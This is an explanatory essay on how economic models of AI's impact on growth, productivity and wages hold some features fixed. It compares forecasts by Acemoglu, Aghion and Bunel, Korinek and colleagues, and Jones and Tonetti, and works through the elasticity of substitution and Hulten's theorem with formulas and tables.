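# Fixed-structure assumptions in models of AI takeoff and economic impact

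## What the models contain and what they hold fixed

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build mathematical models to forecast how AI will affect output, wages and employment, and their forecasts differ widely. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen of them. The lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over a decade. Goldman Sachs forecast 1.5 points. The economists Korinek and Suh simulated an economy in which machines learn to do all work within 20 years, and its growth rate reached about 18 percent a year. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organization Epoch AI, gives about 30 percent a year by 2035 on its default settings, though Ege Erdil, who led the work, does not expect growth that fast so soon. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year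 since 1900. A 2021 report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the term "explosive growth" for a rate of 30 percent, at which the economy doubles every two to three years. Writers on AI call such a sharp acceleration, in the economy or in AI's own development, a takeoff.

Some of the gap reflects different views of what AI will be able to do. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, while in Korinek and Suh's it does everything within twenty. The rest comes from the structure of the models. Each model makes fixed-structure assumptions, which keep some features of the economy unchanged while AI changes others. These features include things such as the list of tasks, how easily one task can stand in for another, and the laws that govern who may do what. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the split between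 the two camps largely to one such assumption, the weight economists give to bottlenecks in production.

Researchers dispute how much of the disagreement is structural. Cunningham thinks the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking 69 economists, along with other groups, to forecast US growth, first without any assumption about AI progress and then under descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. For growth in 2030, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16.1 percent of the variance in forecasts, while disagreement about which level of AI would arrive accounted for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

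That result is lopsided, but it is narrower than it seems. Karger and colleagues concede that two economists given the same scenario may have pictured different AI systems, so some of what they count as disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. The sample also contains few people who would defend the highest forecasts. The median economist expected growth of 3.3 percent in 2030 even if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical work. The survey is therefore good evidence about why mainstream economists differ from one another, but weaker evidence about why they differ from Epoch AI. Some evidence also supports Cunningham. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran a single model with three settings for AI and its effects on workers, and GDP in 2030 ranged from 1.6 to 32 percent higher than without AI. The forecasts at the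 two extremes differ both in the AI they assume and in the economy they put it into.

### Tasks, output and shares

Most of these models calculate the economy's output from tasks. A task is a kind of work that a person or machine can do, such as checking a contract for problems or asking a patient about past illnesses. A production function is the formula that calculates the quantity of output from the quantities of inputs. Its simplest form has two inputs, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labor. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output.

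In a task-based model, workers or machines produce each task, and a further formula combines the tasks into total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a typical rule, under which a firm automates a task once a unit of it costs less to produce with capital than with labor. Automation in such a model therefore depends on wages and the rental price of machines as well as on what the machines can do. A firm will use a machine that is worse than a person at a task if the machine is cheap enough.

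The cost share of a task or an input is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. The cost share of labor as a whole, called the labor share, is the fraction of national income that workers receive. Karger and colleagues put it at 55.5 percent for the United States in 2025, while Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent. Under perfect competition, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it, so cost shares reflect how much each input matters now. Many forecasts rely on this, but the shares can change.

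Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output that growth in capital and labor does not explain. Suppose the labor share is 60 percent, and in one year the workforce grows by 1 percent and the capital stock by 3 percent. These increases account for 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 percentage points of output growth. If output grew by 2.5 percent, TFP grew by the remaining 0.7 percent. This remainder includes the effects of better technology and of anything else that the count of inputs misses, such as improvements in quality.

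### Substitution between tasks

The most important number in these models is the elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ). It is the percentage by which the quantity of one input rises relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, illustrate it with food and handmade goods. Sigma is below one for food, which has no good substitute, so people spent a large share of their income on it when it was scarce and a smaller share as it became plentiful. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones, so sigma is above one, and people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as they became plentiful.

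The usual production function has constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, meaning that sigma keeps the same value whatever happens to prices and quantities. With two tasks that each start with half of total spending, it is

$$Y=\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,x_2^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where Y is output and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task, all measured relative to their starting level of 1. At sigma exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and its limit, the Cobb-Douglas function, takes its place: here, the square root of x₁ times x₂.

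Suppose the tasks are drafting documents and checking them, and AI makes drafting ten times as productive but leaves checking unchanged. When sigma is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, so output is 1 ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 times its old level. Other values of sigma give quite different answers.

| Sigma | Output when drafting is 10 times as productive | Output when drafting is infinitely productive | Drafting's cost share at 10 times |
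|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit | 76% |

The AI is the same in every row. When sigma is 0.5, even free and unlimited drafting only doubles output, because every document still needs checking and the amount of checking has not increased. Checking is a weak link, a task that limits total output however productive the other tasks become. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people must still decide which matrix to invert. When sigma is 1 or above, output has no ceiling. The last column shows that the task AI improves shrinks to a small share of spending when sigma is below 1 and grows to most of it when sigma is above 1.

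The table also assumes that workers cannot switch tasks, which the formula does not show. If people could move freely from drafting to checking, output at sigma 0.5 would rise to 2.3 times its old level instead of 1.8, and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4, since the whole workforce would end up checking. At sigma 1 mobility makes no difference, and at sigma 2 it raises output again because people move into drafting. *GATE* treats mobility as a choice between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good.

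### Three bodies of work

Growth economics is the oldest of the literatures that bear on these forecasts. It developed around two long-run regularities that Nicholas Kaldor identified in industrial countries in 1957: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and the labor share stays roughly constant. In the revised version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) examine when AI would break both. At present capital and labor are complements, with an elasticity of substitution no greater than one, so the supply of workers limits how much growth additional machines can produce. Lasting growth has instead come from technology that makes each worker more effective, at about 2 percent a year. If AI made capital a good enough substitute for labor, machines could build more machines without that limit. Growth would then accelerate and the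 labor share would fall toward zero, while wages could rise or fall. Economists in this tradition also model research, most often with semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find and lasting growth needs ever more research input. Their models are explicit about mechanisms but usually include little detail about which AI system will be able to do what, or when.

Compute-based takeoff models start with how AI systems are built. In *GATE*, investment buys chips and data centers and pays for research on better hardware and software. This builds a stock of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Using more effective compute for training raises the fraction of tasks that AI can do, and using more to run the trained systems raises the number of "digital workers" available for each of those tasks. A fairly standard growth model then converts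 the automated tasks into output, part of which pays for the next round of chips. This loop can make growth accelerate. It also means that an assumption about, say, the list of tasks affects the forecast repeatedly, because output affects investment, and investment affects how soon AI can do more tasks.

Some labor economists score occupations by how many of their tasks AI could perform, some run experiments comparing workers with and without an AI tool, and some follow workers who lose one job and look for another. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature in *AI and jobs* and found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. Over 70 percent of the experiments concerned simple, well-defined tasks. The exposure scores measure whether automation is technically feasible and leave out the costs, laws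 and habits that determine whether it happens. Most of the theory compares the economy before and after a change and largely leaves out the unemployment in between. Job-search models cover some of that period by giving a software engineer who wants to become an electrician a lower chance of finding work than one who stays in software. They can therefore produce unemployment where a plain growth model keeps everyone employed throughout.

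The three literatures often borrow from each other. Acemoglu's forecast multiplies exposure scores and experimental results by cost shares, and the last stage of *GATE* is textbook growth theory. Researchers can therefore carry a fixed feature from one literature into another without reconsidering whether to hold it fixed.

### Parameters, functional forms and omissions

A modeler can hold a feature fixed by assigning it a constant value, by writing an equation that doesn't let it change, or by leaving it out of the model. Readers can check a constant much more easily than an omission.

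A stated parameter is the most open of these. Korinek and colleagues set sigma at 0.5 and say where the value comes from, so anyone who doubts it can run the model with another. The number of new labor tasks that appear for each task AI automates is also an input to their scenarios, so readers can set it to zero or raise it to match their own expectations.

A model's functional form can determine its answer to a question before anyone chooses parameter values. In a Cobb-Douglas production function with capital and labor, the labor share equals one of the exponents, so no change in technology can alter it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues recount that this form became hard to defend once labor shares had started falling across rich countries in the 1980s, and economists turned to CES functions, which allow technology to favor capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) compares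 several ways of including AI in the same kind of equation. If AI multiplies labor productivity, an advance in AI raises the marginal product of a worker for every possible value of the parameters, so this version rules out harm to wages whatever the data. If AI is added to labor as a perfect substitute, an advance lowers the marginal product of a worker as long as the capital stock stays the same.

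Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the form of their model fixes the list of tasks. The tasks fill an interval of constant length, and a new way of working enters as a better procedure for an old task. For example, people tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor that steers by GPS. They report that adding new goods that need new tasks made the model much more complicated but gave many of the same predictions.

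*GATE* leaves out new tasks, describing its set of tasks as "simple and static". It also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, and it doesn't model how AI companies compete, since a single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions. Omissions are the hardest to weigh because there is no parameter to vary, though the direction of the error is sometimes clear. Korinek and colleagues exclude some of the feedback between research and automation, and conclude that their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. For other things they leave out, such as financial disruption and politics, it would be hard to say with confidence even which direction the error runs.

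When forecasters produce a published range by running a model with a thousand combinations of parameters, every run uses the same equations and leaves out the same factors. The range therefore reflects only uncertainty about the parameters, and it understates how wrong the forecast could be.

### The Lucas critique

Economists' standard reference on this problem is Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which criticizes using equations estimated from past data to predict the effects of a new policy. The equations summarize decisions that people made under the old policy. If the policy changes, people will decide differently, so the equations will change too.

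Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical pattern of high inflation accompanying low unemployment. He imagined sellers who see the price of their own product but cannot observe the general price level. When their price is higher than they expected, they guess that at least part of the difference comes from higher demand for their product, and they produce more. As long as average inflation stays steady, the data will show a stable link between inflation and output. A government that tries to exploit this link by permanently raising inflation will get no extra output, because sellers come to expect the higher inflation and no longer mistake it for demand. The slope of the curve can also change, because sellers treat their own price as weaker evidence of demand when the general price level is more erratic.

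Lucas was writing about policy, so applying his argument to AI is an analogy. In a footnote he even set technology apart, suggesting that the shifts it causes in production functions probably look like random drift. Still, the analogy is good wherever a fixed number in a model represents people's choices. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, measuring the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as a whole does not recover sigma, the elasticity between tasks, because a change in wages also leads firms to automate more tasks or fewer. The measured elasticity mixes technology with decisions about automation, so it may not stay the same when machines' capabilities change. Other fixed features may be closer to physical facts, such as a bicycle's need for two wheels, which doesn't depend on policy or software. Whether a given elasticity or list of tasks reflects choices or something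 closer to physical fact is an empirical question, and much of the argument over AI forecasts depends on the answer.

Every model has to hold some things fixed, and for small changes it hardly matters. Suppose that, in the drafting and checking example, AI makes drafting 10 percent more productive instead of ten times. Output then rises by 4.8 percent at sigma 0.5 and by 4.9 percent at both sigma 1 and sigma 2. Multiplying drafting's half of spending by the 10 percent gain gives 5 percent, which is nearly right whatever the elasticity. For the same reason, total output in a period of small improvements is almost no help in estimating the value of sigma that would apply to a large one.

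The other common defense of holding a feature fixed is that the model covers only a short period. This is often sound, since laws, occupations and the stock of machinery take years to change. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model assumes no rapid progress in robotics, and they would not want to assume that for later years. How long a feature can safely stay fixed also depends on the question. In standard models people can always build more machines in the long run, so the return on capital goes back to its usual level and the gains from AI end up in wages. Until then, the owners of scarce machines keep part of the gains. Assuming a fixed capital stock is therefore fairly accurate for estimating next year's output, but not for estimating who gains over thirty years.

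In his own field, Lucas rejected the short-horizon defense that behavior would shift slowly enough for the old equations to hold for a few quarters. He called this hope "both false and misleading", since some policies change behavior at once. His example was an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge, which people pay largely by saving less, so spending falls by less than the old equations predict. AI can also bring large changes over a short horizon. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labor share, which growth economists long treated as a constant, drops from 60 to 45 percent in about four years.

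## Adding up savings at today's cost shares

In the drafting and checking example, multiplying drafting's share of spending by its gain in productivity was nearly right for a 10 percent improvement, whatever the elasticity. This follows from a general result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Several well-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, including Acemoglu's very low one, apply Hulten's result directly by adding up AI's savings on each task, weighted by what the economy spends on that task today.

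### Hulten's theorem

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write the theorem as

$$d\log \mathrm{TFP}=\sum_i \lambda_i\, d\log A_i$$

where A is the productivity of a producer and λ is its Domar weight, meaning its sales divided by GDP. When the producers are industries, the weights add up to more than one, because the steel in a car counts in the steelmaker's sales and again in the carmaker's. In a model where tasks combine directly into final output, nothing counts twice, and the weight of a task is its cost share.

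Suppose an economy spends 5 percent of its income on bookkeeping, and a new tool cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10 percent. If everyone kept doing the same amount of every task, this would free 0.5 percent of the economy's resources, enough to produce about 0.5 percent more of everything. In practice people will adjust a little, perhaps by keeping more detailed books. But in an efficient economy, the last dollar spent on each task was already buying the same amount of value, so moving a few dollars between tasks gains almost nothing, a result called the envelope theorem. The gain from these adjustments grows with the square of the cost saving, so it is negligible when the saving is small.

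A forecaster who relies on Hulten's theorem therefore needs only spending data and an estimate of the savings, and doesn't have to know the elasticity of substitution, which firms supply which, or how easily workers change jobs. Baqaee and Farhi think this convenience has led economists to pay too little attention to how production is organized.

The theorem applies only to small changes in an efficient economy. Suppose a monopolist restricts output to keep its price high. An extra dollar of resources would then be worth more in that industry than elsewhere. A change that moves resources into or out of the industry would therefore have an effect that the formula leaves out, even if the change is small. A law that keeps qualified people out of an occupation causes the same problem. This problem could matter for AI, since a few large firms dominate the supply of data and computing power.

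### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of the theorem in which the gain over ten years is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{TFP gain}=\text{exposed share}\times\text{profitable share}\times\text{saving}\times\text{labor share}$$

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect. Acemoglu puts it at 19.9 percent, based on Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who judged whether a language model could significantly reduce the time each task takes, by replacing the worker or helping them.

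Firms will use AI on a task only if it is profitable. To estimate the profitable share of tasks, Acemoglu uses a study by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) of computer vision, software that interprets images. They found that, at current costs, American firms would gain from adopting it in only 23 percent of the tasks where it could work. Multiplying 19.9 percent by 23 percent gives the 4.6 percent of tasks that AI affects within the decade.

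Acemoglu averages the results of two experiments to get a saving of 27 percent. Noy and Zhang (2023) found a gain of 40 percent for professionals using ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) found 14 percent for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Acemoglu leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 percent, because the task was too narrow.

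These are savings on labor, which accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks. The estimated TFP gain is therefore 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years and about 0.07 percentage points a year. The MIT article *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's corresponding forecast for the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in more capital.

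Acemoglu's figure was 0.71 percent in his first draft. He reduced it to 0.55 percent, arguing that AI will do less well at tasks where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a Marginal Revolution blog post about the draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), warned readers not to mistake 0.71 percent over a decade for 0.71 percentage points a year. He said the yearly figure seemed plausible to him.

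### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024) got almost exactly that larger number in *AI and Growth*. They kept Acemoglu's formula but chose different inputs: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 0.68 percentage points a year. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (2026), from a research center at MIT, compares the two calculations. The last column below shows how much of the gap comes from each input, using logarithms of the ratios so that the shares add up to 100 percent.

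| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Profitable share of exposed tasks | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving on labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 | |

Nearly half of the gap comes from exposure. Aghion and Bunel's exposure estimate of 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who scored the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks that make them up. A task-based study by Gmyrek and colleagues (2023) found 18.5 percent for rich countries, close to Acemoglu's task-based figure, so the threefold difference comes mainly from how exposure is defined. Aghion and Bunel also had to treat a share of tasks as a share of GDP, which is accurate only if the exposed tasks are not concentrated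 in a few sectors.

The four inputs are also not independent, because a looser definition of exposure should bring in tasks where AI helps less. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent rests on a broad definition, but they pair it with savings from experiments on tasks that suited AI well, such as writing and programming. This probably makes their estimate too high for the AI systems that the experiments tested.

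Aghion and Bunel are more convincing about profitability. Keeping the profitable share at 23 percent for ten years amounts to assuming that AI won't get any cheaper to use. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves calculated that if costs fell by half every year, the share would rise to about 80 percent within ten years. Aghion and Bunel chose a slower decline of 22 percent a year, based on the recent trend in the price of computing, which gives about 50 percent. Both papers still rely on a study of computer vision for a number meant to describe AI in general.

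Aghion and Bunel include the programmers in their estimate of the saving, and for customer service they use the longer-run gain of about 25 percent instead of the first month's 14 percent. They also ran the formula with the lowest and highest values they considered reasonable for each input, and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

This dispute fits Cunningham's view that forecasters disagree about the AI and not about the economics, because it does not concern the structure of the economy. Larger inputs produce even larger estimates, so the formula does not guarantee a low forecast. Anthropic researchers estimated, according to TIME, that AI models already available could add 1.1 points a year to TFP growth if their use spread fully within a decade. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects half of tasks, does 60 percent of the work on them and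 more than doubles productivity where it is used. The MIT Stone Center converts that result to 2.1 points a year.

Estimates that don't depend on these four inputs offer a rough check. Aghion and Bunel also found that annual labor productivity growth rose by 1.3 points with electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points with information technology in the United States around 2000. Output per worker grows faster than TFP because capital grows along with output. At a labor share of 60 percent, these gains correspond to roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points of TFP growth. In a talk abstract published by the research institute MS2Discovery, the economist Jonathan Haskel used past investment in software, data and other intangible assets to forecast that AI would add up to 1 point to labor productivity growth in the United States and 0.3 in Europe.

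The historical comparison favors Aghion and Bunel's estimate over Acemoglu's, but it is also a reason for caution. The gains from electricity included new products, new factory layouts and better machines. Aghion and Bunel estimate gains about as large from savings on existing tasks alone, so either AI will have a larger economic effect than electricity did or their inputs are too optimistic.

### What the calculation omits

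In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity by taking over a worker's task, helping the worker do it, improving the machines that already do a task, or creating new tasks. His estimate counts only the savings from the first two. He also leaves out faster scientific progress.

He gives little space to improvements in machines, which he calls the deepening of automation. His reason is that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. This is a weak reason, because the neural networks behind chatbots also control robots and detect credit card fraud. Jones and Tonetti give a stronger reason to worry about the omission. When automation is gradual, a firm switches from a worker to a machine at the point where they cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterward because machines improve faster than people, by at least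 3 percentage points a year across the sectors Jones and Tonetti studied.

Generative AI was less gradual, and a tool that is already much cheaper than a worker does bring an immediate gain. But the saving would keep growing after adoption. If AI takes over a task at a saving of 27 percent and then improves 3 percent a year faster than a person would have, the saving reaches about 46 percent after ten years, while Acemoglu's formula still uses 27 percent.

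Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could add more to wages and productivity than savings on old ones do, but he leaves them out because he can't yet identify them. "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" he asked in the MIT article. He does model harmful new tasks, such as producing misinformation and manipulative advertising. He calculates that these could raise GDP by 2 percent while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent.

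Acemoglu extrapolates the harmful new tasks from studies of social media, a different technology, but makes no similar extrapolation for useful ones. Entering zero for the useful tasks is a forecast, even though nobody knows what the new tasks will be. Economists could use existing theories of how new tasks appear to estimate a different number.

Acemoglu leaves out research because he doesn't expect large scientific advances from AI to affect the economy within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out of their estimate, which they therefore regard as a possible lower bound. They expect better research to raise growth permanently, whereas savings on existing tasks raise it only until everyone has adopted AI. They concede that the timing is very uncertain. An AI system may propose millions of new materials, for example, but someone still has to make and test them. Results from Korinek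 and colleagues give Acemoglu's position some support over a short horizon. In their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, although their model leaves out some of the feedback.

The formula also has no term for reorganizing work. Most of the experiments behind it gave an AI tool to people whose jobs otherwise stayed the same. Aghion and Bunel recount that factories gained little from electricity for about thirty years because they kept their machines lined up along a central drive shaft. Productivity rose once each machine had its own motor and could be placed to suit the work. So reorganization can eventually add a great deal, but the time it takes is a reason to expect smaller gains in the first decade.

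### When the shares move

All these omissions probably make the long-run estimate too low. Holding cost shares fixed can make it too high. When tasks are complements, a task that becomes cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, as drafting did at a sigma of 0.5. Each further improvement in that task then adds less to output than its original share implies.

Baqaee and Farhi worked out how to correct for this. Hulten's theorem uses the Domar weight before the change, and their second-order result accounts for how the weight responds to it. For a change in one task this amounts to using the average of the weights before and after:

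$$\Delta\log Y\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_{\text{before}}+\lambda_{\text{after}}\right)\Delta\log A$$

In the earlier example, drafting began with half of total spending and became ten times as productive. Hulten's theorem implies that output rises to 3.2 times its old level at every value of sigma. This is right only when sigma is 1, because the shares then stay constant. At sigma 2, drafting's share rises to 76 percent, and the corrected formula gives 4.3, which matches the exact answer to one decimal place. At sigma 0.5, the share falls to 9 percent, and the formula gives 2.0, while the exact answer is 1.8. The correction removes most of the error, but a tenfold change is too large for it to remove all of it.

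Baqaee and Farhi's examples mostly concern losses. A 50 percent fall in productivity would obviously do more damage in electricity generation than at Walmart, because other industries can't do without electricity. Hulten's theorem implies equal damage, since each has sales of about 4 percent of US GDP. The rise in oil prices in the 1970s increased oil's share of world spending, and accounting for this raised their estimate of the damage from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. Complementarity makes losses larger and gains smaller than the theorem implies. They add that the pattern reverses among firms in the same industry, which are usually substitutes.

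For the AI forecasts above, the correction is small. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, weighted by labor costs, does 40 percent of the work on them, and reduces the cost of that work by 0.45 log points, or about 36 percent. With a labor share of 0.6, the first-order gain in TFP is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032. Their exact answer is 0.029. The exact gain is lower because the work that AI does falls from 7.2 percent of all spending to about 5.8 percent at their sigma of 0.5. The averaging formula uses the average of these shares, 6.5 percent, which gives 0.065 × 0.45 = 0.029.

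The same adjustment would reduce Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.66 to about 0.62 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's from 6.8 to about 6.3 percent. Both changes are small compared with the tenfold gap between the two estimates. The MIT Stone Center finds that the first-order rule comes close even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, who warn that it may be too inaccurate there. The rule gives 14.4 percent, compared with the published 13.4 percent.

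The rule fails when AI makes a large part of the economy's work very cheap. Suppose the cost of tasks that make up 30 percent of spending falls by 90 percent, and workers and machines can move freely between tasks. Output doubles according to Hulten's theorem, but it actually rises to 1.6 times the old level if sigma is 0.5, and 3.7 times if sigma is 2. The forecasts of explosive growth assume changes at least this large, so nobody can check them by adding up savings at today's shares.

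Small changes can also accumulate until the shares are badly out of date. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US spending shifted toward industries with slow productivity growth between 1948 and 2014, and that this reduced total TFP growth over the period by 20 percentage points. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease. A statistician measuring past growth can account for it by updating the shares every year, but a forecaster has to predict the shares, which requires the elasticity of substitution.

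## How far cheap tasks can replace scarce ones

Growth economists who model AI usually set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, which makes cheap tasks poor replacements for scarce ones. They do so partly because of Baumol's cost disease, the shift of spending toward industries with slow productivity growth, which William Baumol described in 1967. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) explores whether automation drives this shift.

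In their model, each task takes one unit of labor until someone automates it and one unit of capital afterward. If machines do a fraction β of all tasks, the capital stock is K and the workforce is L, then

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labor share}}=\left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

When machines take over more tasks, the first term grows and a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. When firms accumulate machines, the second term shrinks, because the things machines make become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Suppose sigma is 0.5, machines do 80 percent of tasks, and there are 32 units of capital per worker. The ratio is 16 ÷ 32, so capital earns a third of income. If machines then take over half of the remaining tasks, the first term rises from 16 to 81, and capital's share will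 be a third again if capital per worker rises to 162 units.

This may explain why a century and a half of automation did so little to change the growth rate or the labor share. In one simulation, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third even though machines end up doing nearly everything. Workers keep about two-thirds because the few tasks left to them are essential and scarce. However, the simulation assumes that machines never get better at the tasks they already do. If they do, either growth or the capital share tends to rise over time.

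### When growth explodes

Aghion and colleagues also asked when automation would make growth accelerate without limit, a stricter standard than the 30 percent a year that Open Philanthropy called explosive. Growth would accelerate this way if machines did every task in producing goods, since each improvement in technology would then raise the growth rate further. If machines did all the research, and past ideas made new ones easier to find, output would become infinite by a definite date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means only that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

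Sigma determines how complete automation must be for growth to explode. If sigma is below one, a single group of essential tasks that only people can do prevents the explosion. If it is exactly one, partial automation can suffice. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output still reaches infinity if technology raises output strongly enough. Trammell found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one. If sigma were above one in research, growth would explode without any automation, because machines could stand in for researchers. Aghion and colleagues see this as one reason to assume a value below one. Growth that has stayed near 2 percent for so long is good evidence against values well above one, but it doesn't favor 0.3 over 0.9.

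If sigma is below one, tasks that nobody can improve much will hold back output even under full automation. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, for example, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and are subject to physical limits.

### What free cognitive work would add

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this argument. (Charles Jones is also one of the two Joneses who wrote with Aghion.) They begin with an extreme case in which some tasks become infinitely productive. Let these tasks have a cost share of s, and measure all quantities relative to their starting levels. The CES formula is then

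$$Y^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}=s\,x_1^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-s)\,x_2^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

When sigma is below one, the exponent on x₁ is negative, so the first term vanishes as x₁ goes to infinity. If the amount of the other tasks stays at 1, only 1 − s remains on the right, and output becomes

$$Y=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

They apply this to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and to cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labor and therefore about a third of GDP.

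| Sigma | Gain in GDP from free software | Gain in GDP from free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 (their baseline) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | about 3,700% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The software figures cover only what software does now. If cheaper programming let computers take over other tasks as well, that gain would be additional. For cognitive work, the gain depends mostly on sigma. A value of 0.3 implies a good decade of growth, while 0.75 implies a transformed economy. The gain also depends on the size of the share. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes a version of the calculation that Jones published in that journal in the summer. In that version, cognitive labor makes up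 half of all inputs, and replacing it raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives this result at a sigma of 0.2 and would give 35 percent at 0.3.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle, which is a strong assumption when half the workforce loses its tasks. Suppose all the cognitive workers moved into physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, while the stock of machines stayed the same. The amount of physical work would double, and at a sigma of 0.3 output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. New investment would then raise output further. So even at a low elasticity, the 19 percent gain is AI's effect before the economy adjusts.

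### Measuring past automation

The pace of automation determines how quickly the weak links disappear, but no statistical agency measures it. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry they studied and to estimate how automated each task was in different years. Across the private business sector, the automated fraction rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

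They combine this rate with official data on output and inputs. In their model,

$$\text{TFP growth}=\text{baseline}+\text{capital share}\times(\text{machine growth}-\text{worker growth})$$

where the baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus all other sources of TFP growth. To find it, they start from the growth of labor-augmenting productivity, a measure close to output per worker, which was 2.3 percent a year. Some of this growth occurred only because automation concentrated workers on fewer tasks. At a sigma of 0.3, that effect is 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points, and it leaves a baseline of about −0.1. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital earned 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

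These numbers are bounds, so the true baseline could be lower and the true gap larger. They depend on the assumption that firms automate the tasks where labor is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, is often easy for machines, and vice versa. It is plausible that people have hardly improved at their tasks in seventy years. The official data already remove the effect of more schooling, and a college graduate without a computer probably inverts matrices or writes essays little better than a graduate did in 1950.

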